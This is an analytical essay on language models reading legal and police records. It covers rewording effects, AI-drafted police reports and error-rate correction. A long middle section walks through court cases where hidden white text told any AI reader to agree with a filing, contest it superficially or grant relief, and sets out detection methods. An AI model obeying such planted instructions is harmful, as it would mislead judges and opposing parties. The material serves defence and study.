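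*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a paper on models that decide consumers' complaints about financial firms, sets a stricter test for whether a rewrite keeps the same facts. Models compare each restyled complaint with the original and list any change in amounts, dates, responsibility or the order of events. They also check how certain each claim is, so "the bank made an error" and "I think the bank may have made an error" count as different facts. Rewritten police reports should be checked the same way, because an officer who "saw" a man try a door handle has claimed more than one who "believed" the man did.

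Neutral rewording seems to make little difference on average. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models had to find the step at which something went wrong in 285 step-by-step records. GPT-4.1 was right on 174 of the originals and 178 after another model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 167 to 168. The margins of error allow a true change of up to about five percentage points for GPT-4.1 and three or four for Claude. The rewording did affect a separate text classifier, whose score fell from 100% to 95.8%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about models' decisions and also found its results robust, but cautions that other rewordings might still have an effect.

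These results are reassuring about accidental differences in style, but less so about an author who wants a particular verdict. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, and an author who sees the verdict before filing can keep the version that helps. Suppose a rewording that leaves the facts unchanged turns an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one 5% of the time. With five independent attempts, the author would get a favourable verdict about 23% of the time.

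### From companies to police forces

The result on lawsuits is probably the most relevant to police. Companies adapted their filings less where the legal risk was higher. This fits the earlier inequality, where an officer weighs the benefit of altering a record against the chance and consequences of getting caught. This result suggests that penalties can discourage favourable wording as well as false statements, but it comes from comparing industries and could reflect other differences between them.

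Companies and police officers write in very different circumstances. A company has weeks to prepare an annual report, and communications staff and lawyers go over each sentence. Good wording may raise its share price, though investors may sue if the wording is misleading. An officer types a narrative alone in a car, perhaps several times a shift, and usually gains nothing from wording it especially well. Most officers would have neither the time nor the information to work out which phrases lead a model to a more favourable assessment, unless the department sent them the model's assessments.

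They may not need to work it out themselves, however. A supervisor could put a successful phrase into a template, or an instructor could teach it to every recruit. Software that drafts reports could spread it even faster. Companies offer a parallel. Fortune (2026) reports that Barron's found one sentence pattern typical of AI writing in 49 documents from large US companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Probably nobody planned the increase. Hassani and colleagues also found very similar styles across companies' climate disclosures and suspect imitation.

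A phrase that spread through a police force in this way could raise the share of stops that a model judges lawful, even if no officer meant to deceive the model.

Police reports also differ from company filings in how a writer can get a favourable verdict. A company can improve a tone score by replacing "declined" with a milder word, and its accounts will still show the decline. But a model that checks for reasonable articulable suspicion looks for specific facts, so a milder or more confident tone shouldn't help much if the model works as intended. An officer with an inadequate narrative has to add a factual claim, and police reports don't come with audited accounts that would show whether the claim is true.

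## Hidden instructions in court filings

In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States found filings with hidden text addressed to any AI model that might process them. This technique, called prompt injection, is meant to make the model misread the record. Every visible statement in such a filing may be true, but if the injection works, the model makes an error that the filing's author intended.

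### Why a model may obey a document

A model receives the prompt and the document as one string of text, so developers mark where the prompt ends and the document begins, and they train the model to follow instructions only from the prompt. Models learn this distinction from examples and sometimes get it wrong. If a motion contains an instruction for AI systems to agree with it, the model may report the instruction, ignore it or follow it.

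Software can't remove hidden instructions by deleting everything that sounds like an order, because legal documents are full of legitimate orders and requests, such as a motion's request that the court grant it. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) describes a detector for Brazilian lawyers that has to distinguish orders meant for a machine from standard phrases such as "cite-se", an order to serve papers on the defendant.

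### The Brazilian cases

The first widely reported ruling came from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. A man who had operated tractors on a farm was suing his employer for overtime and other pay. His lawyers' petition contained an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

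Brazil's labour courts have their own AI tool, Galileu, to help judges work through case documents. It detected the hidden sentence, alerted the judge and excluded the sentence from its processing, according to a court notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). The judge examined the text himself before acting on the alert. On 12 May 2026 he fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,000 or $16,000. He could have fined them twice as much, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*.

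The lawyers denied trying to influence a judge. In a statement quoted in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said that they had aimed the command at the other side's reply and wanted to protect their client from AI. The command's wording supports their claim about the target, since defendants are the ones who contest petitions. But this is a weak excuse, because it amounts to sabotaging the opposing lawyer's work. The judge had found that the lawyers wanted either a superficial defence or a compromised draft judgment. The employer never filed a defence, and the worker won part of his claim, according to an article from the Mato Grosso bar, OAB-MT.

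The Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days but soon lifted one lawyer's suspension after a technical check did not confirm that she had worked on the electronic file, as Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* reports. Hidden text is strong evidence that somebody meant to manipulate a reader's software, but it doesn't identify the person. A lawyer who signs a colleague's draft or reuses a downloaded template could unknowingly file a hidden command.

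Other Brazilian courts soon reported similar attempts. In Bahia, Galileu flagged a hidden prompt in a labour case and the court sanctioned the lawyer, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). São Paulo state judges found that a series of standardised petitions by one lawyer contained hidden commands for an AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief, according to Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026).

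The purpose of a hidden instruction isn't always clear. Bernardes (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*, describes a defence filing at Brazil's Supreme Court with a hidden line that meant "Deny all GPT commands". The line didn't specify an outcome, and it might have been meant to stop AI from processing the filing at all. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined the lawyer R$5,000 anyway and, according to Estado de Minas, rejected the lawyer's claim not to have known about the text.

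### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the American case, Matthew Elliott was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut without a lawyer. The court clerk had denied his request for a default, a step towards winning without a trial when the other side has failed to respond properly. On 24 July 2026 he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default".

Judge Walter Spader noticed odd patches of white space in two of Elliott's filings while reading them on paper, according to the law firm Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). The patches contained white text in what the judge's decision calls "tiny-point type". The decision gives no exact size, but Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) puts it at 3-point. The text was an instruction for any AI model to agree with the filing and to help reverse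 the clerk's denial.

On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing and warned him about concealed text. Elliott hid more text in three further filings, two of them on the morning of the hearing. These messages were only jokes, such as a greeting and a link to a video. On 6 August Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so he must now file in person at the clerk's office. The case continues.

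The hidden instruction had no effect on any ruling, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings and Spader had read the motion in print before denying it. He still held that the attempt deserved a sanction, whether or not an AI read the text. Spader isn't opposed to the technology. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, notes that he used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas ruling and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. He cited the Parauapebas ruling because he could find no American decision on the point.

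Connecticut had recently adopted a court rule that requires people to verify what an AI tool produces, but the rule doesn't cover tampering with what goes into the tool. Spader relied instead on the general duty of honesty towards the court and on the court's power to protect its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message one side sends to the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid these because the other side gets no chance to answer.

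Hidden text in a filing is comparable to a private letter to the judge, but in one respect it is worse. A judge who receives a letter can show it to the other side, but may never learn of an attempt to influence the case through a hidden command that the judge's software followed. If the command reaches only the opposing lawyer's software, as the Brazilian lawyers said they intended, it is closer to tampering with an opponent's files.

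### The audit defence

Elliott said he had been auditing the court as a "dutiful citizen". Some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them.

The worry behind this is reasonable. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, points out that American courts' policies on AI-assisted review vary and aren't always public, so litigants may not know whether AI has processed their filings. But Elliott could have asked the court openly, and Spader told him he was free to address the use of AI in visible text.

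Elliott's test was also badly designed. If the court had denied the motion again, he couldn't have told whether it had used no AI or a model that ignored his instruction. If the court had granted the motion, the judge might have just agreed with his argument. An audit also doesn't need an instruction that would help the auditor win his case. A person discovered the text without any AI, although Elliott had told Koebler that nobody would ever discover it if the court used no AI. Spader didn't believe Elliott's explanation, and the later jokes made it even less convincing.

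### How often it happens and how often it works

The number of cases courts have reported is a poor measure of how common hidden instructions are. Brazilian courts use tools to search for them, while the Connecticut filings were discovered because one judge noticed gaps on a page. One person can also account for several filings, as with the São Paulo petitions.

The law firm Alston & Bird writes that job applicants "routinely" submit résumés with hidden commands, though it gives no figures. Hidden commands are probably rarer in court filings, because a lawyer can lose a licence over one, while a job applicant usually risks only rejection. But courts handle so many documents that even a very low rate could produce cases regularly.

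Evidence on whether models follow hidden instructions is also limited. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that some lawyers ran their own tests, in which some models quickly detected and flagged the instructions but others did not. Passing one such test is weak evidence, because a model that follows hidden instructions half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. Showing with 95% confidence that a model follows fewer than 1% of such instructions would take about 300 independent tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to instructions like those tested.

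A low failure rate would not be enough to protect against someone who files many petitions. Suppose a model follows a hidden instruction 1% of the time, and a lawyer puts one in each of 100 petitions. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the model follows at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether that changes a ruling depends on how the judge uses the model's answer.

### Comparing what people see with what software extracts

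The most direct defence is to compare the text visible on the page with the text the model would receive. Software makes an image of each page, uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the visible text, and checks it against the model's input. If OCR finds 1,200 words and the input contains 1,260, someone should review the extra 60 before the document goes to the model.

OCR usually misses white text on a white background because it works from the page image, where the letters are indistinguishable from the background. Extracting text directly from the file recovers them, so comparing the two outputs can reveal hidden text. Harris Beach Murtha writes that OCR also picks up white-on-white text, which would ruin the comparison, but this is mistaken about the usual case.

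Some differences will have innocent causes. OCR misreads letters, and a file may contain picture descriptions for blind readers. A badly redacted document can still contain the words under the black bars, which is another reason to check it before giving it to a model. So a person has to look at the differences, as the judge in Parauapebas did.

Lawyers can do a rough check by hand, comparing the text they see on the page with the text in the file. Alston & Bird suggests pasting a PDF's text into a plain-text editor, which removes the original colour and size of the type. Holland & Hart also recommends checking the metadata, the information stored with a file about its author and history. The comparison must include metadata if the model receives it. It also requires the original file, which an agency may no longer have if it stored only a converted copy.

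The comparison would flag both hidden commands and hidden false statements of fact, because it doesn't depend on what the hidden words mean. Software trained to recognise commands could easily miss the false statements.

A court could also give the model only the OCR text, which would keep most hidden text from reaching it. Requiring Elliott to file on paper would have much the same effect. However, OCR will sometimes garble a name or a date.

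CIJMG (2026), a technical note from the courts of Minas Gerais, calls the judge's own conduct and uninterrupted human control the most effective barrier to hidden instructions. This holds for a judge who reads the filing itself, as Spader did. But a judge who reads only the model's summary is formally in control and has no way of noticing that the summary is skewed. Even careful readers of the original can miss white text if it leaves no obvious gap.

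None of this helps against a false statement that is visible on the page. In the invented report from the first section, the officer claims that a man was "pulling on door handles". Those words appear both on the page and in the extracted text, so the two match. They would also match for a company filing that describes bad news favourably.

Alston & Bird also recommends comparing a model's summary with the original, but this check has a similar limit. For eDiscovery Today's *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* (2026), the writer asked ChatGPT to summarise the Elliott decision, and it described Elliott's hidden link as leading to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. The decision says "Nosferatu" and never mentions SpongeBob, so he warned his readers always to check the AI. According to Koebler, the link led to a scene from SpongeBob SquarePants with Nosferatu in it,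 so the summary was right about the video even though it didn't match the decision.

### Litigants and public institutions

Nearly all the people behind these hidden instructions were litigants or their lawyers. Estado de Minas reports one case in which the litigant was a municipality. According to the newspaper, a panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice fined the municipality 10% of the value of the claim in September 2026 because an appeal signed by its attorney contained a hidden command. The article also promotes a company's detector, so the case needs confirmation from the court's own records. None of these cases involves a police force or a regulator hiding instructions in its own records.

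Police officers probably have less use for hidden instructions than litigants do. A litigant has to persuade a court that may already have ruled against him, while an officer writes the account that everyone else starts from. An officer who wants a model to judge a stop lawful can add a false detail in plain view and later say he misremembered. White text on a white background is much harder to explain away, and Spader treated the hiding itself as evidence of bad intent.

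But police files also contain documents that officers didn't write. Spader warned that a witness statement, an expert report or any other incoming document could contain hidden instructions. The software in the British police pilots will sort and summarise digital evidence, some of which may come from suspects' own phones and computers. A suspect who expected this could hide a command on one of these devices, and it would enter the case file without any officer doing anything wrong.

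## Police reports drafted by a language model

Police forces have also begun to use language models to write reports. The best-known product, Draft One, drafts an officer's narrative from body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work for Axon, reports that 326 agencies were piloting the system. Canada's national police are testing it on cases from traffic tickets to serious offences, but not on major crimes such as murder, according to rdnewsnow's *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026).

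Officers wrote the first drafts of the police reports discussed so far. With Draft One, software generates most of the first draft, and the officer decides what to keep.

### From audio to a signed report

After an incident, the officer selects a recording and enters a few details, such as the type of incident, how serious it was and whether anyone was arrested. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. Draft One then sends the transcript to a language model with Axon's standing instructions, and the model returns a narrative. In one case, the software took eight seconds to write up a search that lasted nearly an hour, and an Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press (2024) that he would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes on the report.

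Published descriptions disagree about whether the details an officer enters affect the draft. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the draft reflects only the transcript. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), who tested the product with a police department, write in *No Man's Hand* that the model uses both the details and the transcript. The difference matters because a model given the word "felony" and an ambiguous transcript is more likely to choose words that fit a felony.

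Draft One works from a transcript of the audio and doesn't process the video. In the invented stop from the first section, the officer silently watches a man beside a parked car, so the audio contains nothing about door handles. Where the transcript lacks something a report needs, the model writes a bracketed INSERT for the officer to replace. The officer alone would therefore still supply the sentence on which the lawfulness of the stop depends.

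An officer could also introduce a false claim by saying it aloud at the time. The department in the trial trained its officers to describe their actions and observations for the camera, because this makes the drafts more accurate and detailed. But an officer who says "he's pulling on door handles" puts the claim on the recording whether or not it is true. The report will then match the audio, and only the video could contradict it.

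Many errors start in the transcript. Kulkarni and colleagues mention traffic noise, radio chatter and people talking over each other, which can lead the software to attribute one person's words to another. If it attributes an officer's accusation to the suspect, the accusation reads as a confession. Sims recounts in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* that a microphone in Heber City, Utah, picked up a Disney film and the draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, an error the officer noticed.

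Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) says that the company has turned off "all creativity" in the model. This probably means that it set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Suppose that, for a noisy passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a version in which a man made a threat and 0.4 to one in which he didn't. Repeated runs with some randomness would produce both versions, but at temperature zero every run would contain the threat. The setting makes wild inventions less likely, but it can't correct a wrong guess that has the highest probability, and it removes the disagreement between runs that might have alerted someone to the error.

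Before submitting the report, the officer must edit every INSERT placeholder and sign with his full name to confirm that he has reviewed the text. Some drafts also contain planted errors. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a screenshot in which the software has added a nonsense detail for the officer to remove. These safeguards make it harder to submit a draft unread, but an officer can delete a placeholder without adding anything. Axon also told the police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

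### What Axon kept

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One by reading police emails, department policies and Axon's user manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version (EFF, 2025). Once the officer pasted the text into the police report and closed the window, the draft was gone. An Axon product manager told an audience that this was "by design" because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

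The system's logs showed administrators that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. Many departments couldn't list the reports that had been drafted with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it requires each such report to include a sentence mentioning Draft One. Axon had its own list, and exported the data for Frederick when a journalist asked for such reports.

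Axon defended not keeping Draft One's drafts in a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company said that the tool mirrors the existing process, in which police save only the final, approved report, and that the officer remains responsible for all of it. An Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every revision.

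The point about past practice is fair, but the comparison with a word processor is weak, because when an officer rewrites his own sentence, both versions come from someone who was there. EFF objects that a Draft One report combines the work of the officer and Axon, and argues that agencies should keep a record of what each contributed.

Axon's stronger argument is that the recording survives. Anyone with access to it can check a quotation in the report, whoever wrote it. Before body cameras, a court often had only the officer's account. But the recording and the log can't replace the missing draft.

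| Item | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | What people said aloud | What the officer noticed, and who worded the report |
| Usage log | Whether the officer requested a draft and signed | What the draft contained |
| Final report | What the officer signed | Which sentences he wrote |
| First draft | Which sentences the software wrote and the officer changed | Whether he read the ones he left alone |

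### Whose words are they?

Suppose the officer in the invented stop asks, "You were trying those doors, right?" The man answers, "Yeah, no, I'm waiting for a friend." The model writes in its draft that he "acknowledged trying the doors but stated that he was waiting for a friend", and the officer signs the report without changing this sentence. EFF gives a similar example in which a person says "yeah" only to show that he is listening and the software treats it as agreement.

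The recording would show that the sentence is misleading, but not whether the officer misremembered the answer, lied about it or left the model's mistake in place. With the first draft, a defence lawyer could establish that the software wrote the sentence and the officer signed it anyway. Without the draft, an officer who had added the admission himself could blame the software, and an honest officer would struggle to prove that the software made the mistake. EFF warns that officers who lie may therefore escape serious consequences. In the earlier calculation of when an officer gains by lying, a missing draft lowers the chance of getting caught.

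Without the original drafts, a department also cannot measure how well the system works. Suppose auditors compare 1,000 final reports with the recordings and find a false statement in 30 of them. The software may have put errors into 30 drafts and the officers corrected none, or it may have put errors into 300 drafts and the officers corrected 270. The auditors cannot tell from the final reports whether the department needs its officers to check drafts more carefully or needs better software.

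Even saving the draft can't fully separate the officer's memory from the machine's wording, because reading the draft may change what he remembers. The Oklahoma City sergeant praised his report as "100% accurate" and said it included a remark by another officer that he didn't remember hearing. Recovering a true detail is useful, but if he hadn't noticed the remark at the time, it can't have been among his own reasons for what he did next. The legality of a stop depends on what police knew when they made it, and a reader of the report couldn't tell whether he had noticed the remark by then.

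A similar debate arose a few years ago, according to Jotwell, over whether officers should watch their own footage before writing a report, since a camera can capture details they never perceived. Draft One goes further by giving the officer finished sentences. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that such a report shapes decisions about probable cause, detention and plea bargains. An officer could protect his own account by writing a few lines before he opens the draft, though this would take up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

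### When a second model reads the draft

A drafting mistake becomes harder to recognise once another program processes the report. In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a test of Draft One on a past case involving someone with a hidden firearm. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts that the draft described this person as having "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

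The officer caught the error because he went back to the footage. If he hadn't, the force might have used a second model to assess the danger to the woman. Calder and colleagues say British police could soon give language models this kind of task, in which the model answers the questions on a risk assessment form using a witness's interview or statement. The second model would have found a death threat in the text and correctly reported it, because the first model's reading error would have become a record error for the second.

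Agreement between the two models would not be evidence that the threat was real, because the second works only from the first one's text. An officer will also have signed the report before the second model processes it. ACLU (2024), a white paper by the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, so later readers may have nothing to compare it with.

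Audits like the one by Abrams and Choi would face a different problem. Draft One's standard structure includes a passage on the basis for suspicion or probable cause, so an officer who left out his reasons would now probably find an INSERT placeholder there. Many officers would fill it with a true reason they would otherwise have forgotten to record, which is an improvement. Others would type something because the software won't let them continue until they do. Both responses would raise the share of stops that a model judges lawful, and the bare narratives that Abrams and Choi took as a sign of candour would become rare.

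Adams and other researchers found that reports written with the tool also use more complex language and are harder to read. A model trained to judge stops from officers' shorthand may be more or less accurate on these reports. Lawyers would need to label a sample of them before a department could know whether the model's 90.1% accuracy still holds.

### Does drafting save time?

Axon markets Draft One mainly on speed. In a company press release, an officer said that colleagues using it spent 82% less time on reports. Kulkarni and colleagues give a lower figure of 21.93 minutes per report, or about 42% of the usual writing time, based on what users told the company.

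Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the claim in a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and the records system logged when each officer opened and submitted a report. The two groups wrote 755 reports. Reports had previously taken about 55 minutes on average.

| Analysis | Difference with Draft One | 95% interval |
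|---|---|---|
| All reports, in minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All reports, on a logarithmic scale | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
| Without the slowest 5% of reports | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The top row shows the team's preregistered analysis, which is nearly useless because a few reports that stayed open for a very long time dominate the result. The paper calls the trial well powered, but its power calculation assumed a standard deviation of 47 minutes, and the actual one was over 500. The other two rows are much more informative. They are consistent with a small saving, but not with one of 42% or 82%. Leaving out the slowest reports could hide a benefit if the tool mostly speeds those up, but the logarithmic analysis includes them and gives a similar result.

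The same paper also looks at 6,084 reports from a full year. It measures how much officers with Draft One sped up or slowed down after the tool arrived, and compares that with the change among officers without it. If the first group became 8 minutes faster and the second 6, for example, the estimated saving from the tool would be 2 minutes. This analysis found no significant saving either.

Adams, Barter and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, so an automatic draft may add little. The narrative is also only part of the work. Officers must enter every witness, suspect and piece of property separately, and Draft One doesn't do this for them. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried the tool for three months and then gave it up. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved, according to EFF. Manchester also stopped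 using it, Techdirt reports.

Officers in Heber City say that Draft One cuts their writing time by more than half, and one of them says that a rival product, Code Four, saves him six to eight hours a week. These are impressions, which were a poor guide in Manchester, where 48% of the officers who had used the tool said afterwards that it had saved them time. But the Manchester trial covered only one department and an early version of the product. A newer version could save time, as could using the tool in a department whose officers write long narratives and do little data entry.

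Faster report writing also isn't clearly a benefit. An officer can read a two-page draft in a few minutes, but checking it against the recording of an hour-long search could take an hour, longer than the Oklahoma City sergeant would have needed to write the report himself. An officer who saves 80% of his time is almost certainly checking the draft only against his memory.

### Are the reports better?

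In Axon's own study of report quality, 24 experts rated reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones officers had written with Draft One. The Draft One reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) says the study used 60 narratives of each kind, while Kulkarni and colleagues describe 113 pairs. The results are plausible, since language models are best at writing fluent prose. But accuracy wasn't one of the five categories, and a report that contains false statements can still score well for coherence.

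The company also tested for racial bias by changing only the suspect's race in 382 transcripts. It found no significant difference in errors, omissions or incriminating words. This is useful evidence about the drafting step, but the test started from finished transcripts, so it doesn't cover the speech recognition, which might misunderstand some accents more often than others.

Adams and his colleagues later asked 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years, to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to a post by the ACLU, 20 of these had been written with Draft One. The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which ones, but they rated those reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Their overall ratings of the two kinds didn't differ reliably.

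The accuracy result deserves some caution because its p-value is 0.038 and it is one of six ratings the researchers tested. If the tool made no difference and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The AI reports were rated worse on all six, but the same people gave all six ratings, so a general dislike of the style could explain the pattern. Axon's two favourable results, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.019 among five ratings, are open to the same objection.

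The supervisors were also rating how accurate a report seemed. Counting its actual errors requires someone who knows what happened. In a newsletter from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, a detective suggests a training exercise in which people act out a scene, the officer writes a report by hand, and the software then writes another from the body camera. The organisers would know who said what, so they could count the false statements and omissions in both reports. The newsletter also covers Truleo, whose report-writing product runs on an Amazon service with "Guardrails" meant to detect errors in generated text. The same exercise would show how many errors remain in Truleo's reports.

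### Who could have caught it

Supervisors gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks and rated them as less complete, which makes sense for a tool that ignores the video. Yet they approved about 22% of the reports in each group, so any doubts they had about the AI-assisted ones made no difference to whether a report was approved. They weren't approving reports automatically, since they sent back nearly four out of five. The ACLU post argues from the lower marks that experienced police managers aren't fooled by AI prose, but the approval rates suggest otherwise.

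Axon's safeguards concentrate on the officer at the scene because he can tell that a woman denied any threats, while a supervisor who reads only the text can't. But the officer is prone to automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students with a generally reliable computer aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, although they could see the gauges throughout. Students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. The size of the effect may be quite different for officers checking a written narrative.

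Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, expects scrutiny to fade in the same way. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), he describes an officer who checks every detail of the first few drafts, finds them accurate, and after dozens more no longer reads closely enough to notice an invented fact. Planted errors may slow this down, but because they are nonsense, an officer can learn to skim for them and may still miss an invented threat. The police in Frederick told Westword that their officers thoroughly review and edit each draft. That may well be true, but the department can't demonstrate it without the drafts.

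The West Midlands case shows how an AI tool's false statement can get past several people. Microsoft's Copilot described a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that had never taken place. Anyone who ran the query, approved the material or received it could have found this out in a minute from a list of past fixtures. But people have little reason to check a result that supports a conclusion they already favour. The police inspectorate's review in January 2026 blamed confirmation bias, finding that the force had looked for evidence that supported a ban.

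The officials outside the force who relied on the material received it as police intelligence, with nothing to show that part of it came from a chatbot. Calder and colleagues recount that even the chief constable at first gave Parliament the wrong source. A label on the statement might have prompted someone to check it.

### What California and Utah require

Some prosecutors have decided not to rely on officers' review of AI drafts. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it won't accept narratives written with the help of AI for now. Utah and California allow them under conditions set by Utah's Senate Bill 180, which took effect in May 2025, and California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026.

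| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report names the AI program and states that AI wrote it fully or in part | The report states that it contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer signs that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true | The author certifies that he checked it for accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the final report | Not required |
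| Audit trail | Shows who used the AI and which recordings it drew on | Not required |

Utah's law would have helped in a case like West Midlands, because later readers can see from the required label that a machine wrote some of the text. The label also makes the reports searchable, as in Palm Beach County. But readers can't tell from it which sentences to doubt, and they will soon stop noticing it if every report in a department carries it. The certification adds little to the signature that Draft One already required.

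California's rule on drafts goes much further. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that police in the state could not lawfully use Draft One under it unless the product's design at the time was changed. A defence lawyer who obtains the first draft can compare it with the final report and the recording to see which errors the officer fixed, missed or added. A department can do the same for a random sample of reports to learn how often its officers correct the software.

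Under the same law, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. This protects him from a lawyer who might present the model's mistake as his own earlier account and accuse him of changing his story. It should also reduce any fear of correcting the draft, since heavy edits are a sign that he did his job.

The law still has gaps. It requires agencies to keep the first draft, so if an officer generates a second one and works from that, the saved draft may not be the one the officer used. Agencies don't have to keep the instructions Axon gave the model or record which version of the model wrote the draft, although either could explain an error that appears in hundreds of reports. Nobody has to compare the draft with the final report, and in most cases that will happen only if a defendant contests the facts and has a lawyer with time to do it.

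### ChatGPT and a use-of-force report

Officers can draft reports with AI even if their department hasn't bought a tool for it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some already use publicly available tools, which have no INSERT statements, planted errors or log that a supervisor can inspect.

Protesters and journalists in Chicago sued in federal court over the force that immigration agents used against them, and Judge Sara Ellis granted a preliminary injunction restricting it. In a footnote to her November 2025 opinion, she described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for his report from a short sentence about an encounter and several images. She wrote that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why the reports didn't match the footage.

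The agent's method was considerably riskier than Draft One's because ChatGPT had only one sentence and a few pictures to work from, rather than a full transcript of what people said. A model given so little has to supply most of the story itself, and it will tend to fill in what usually happens in such reports. The most important facts in a use-of-force case include what the agent saw and how threatened he felt, and ChatGPT had neither unless he typed them in.

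The remark has little legal force. Ellis offered ChatGPT only as a possible explanation for the discrepancies. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, later vacated the injunction after the dispute had become moot, and its decision did not depend on whether she was right about the reports. Police1 notes that the case set no binding rule on how police may write reports.

Her finding that the reports conflicted with the video didn't depend on who or what had written them. But the court learned about the agent's use of ChatGPT only because his own camera recorded it.

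## Checks on the record and on the model's reading

In Chicago, footage contradicted the agents' reports, and Judge Ellis saw it because protesters and journalists had sued. Courts never test most official records against independent evidence, so anyone who uses a model on them has to decide which to check and against what. Checking for the model's misreadings will usually not reveal an officer's false statement.

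### Expert labels on a random sample

A validation sample is a set of randomly chosen records that experts label so that an agency can estimate how often the model misreads records. The sample has to be random because other samples give misleading error rates. For example, if a department tests its model only on narratives that a sergeant has already questioned, the sample will contain mostly difficult cases and the model will seem less accurate than it is.

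The experts should label the sample before they see the model's answers. Two experts should separately label at least part of it, because some of the model's apparent errors may be cases on which lawyers disagree, as they did in the city that Abrams and Choi studied.

The labels make it possible to calculate the model's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of records with some feature, such as an unlawful stop, that the model flags. Specificity is the share of records without the feature that the model correctly leaves unflagged. The flags are then a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

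flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model flags 23% of 10,000 stop narratives as unlawful, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The true rate is (0.23 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.80, or about 16%. That is about 1,625 unlawful stops, of which the model correctly flags roughly 1,460. These are 64% of its 2,300 flags, and the other 840 or so are lawful stops.

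The correction can also raise a figure. Abrams and Choi's best model misses more unlawful stops than it wrongly flags lawful ones, so on the rough estimate given earlier, it would flag about 18% of stops, while the attorneys found 19.7% unlawful.

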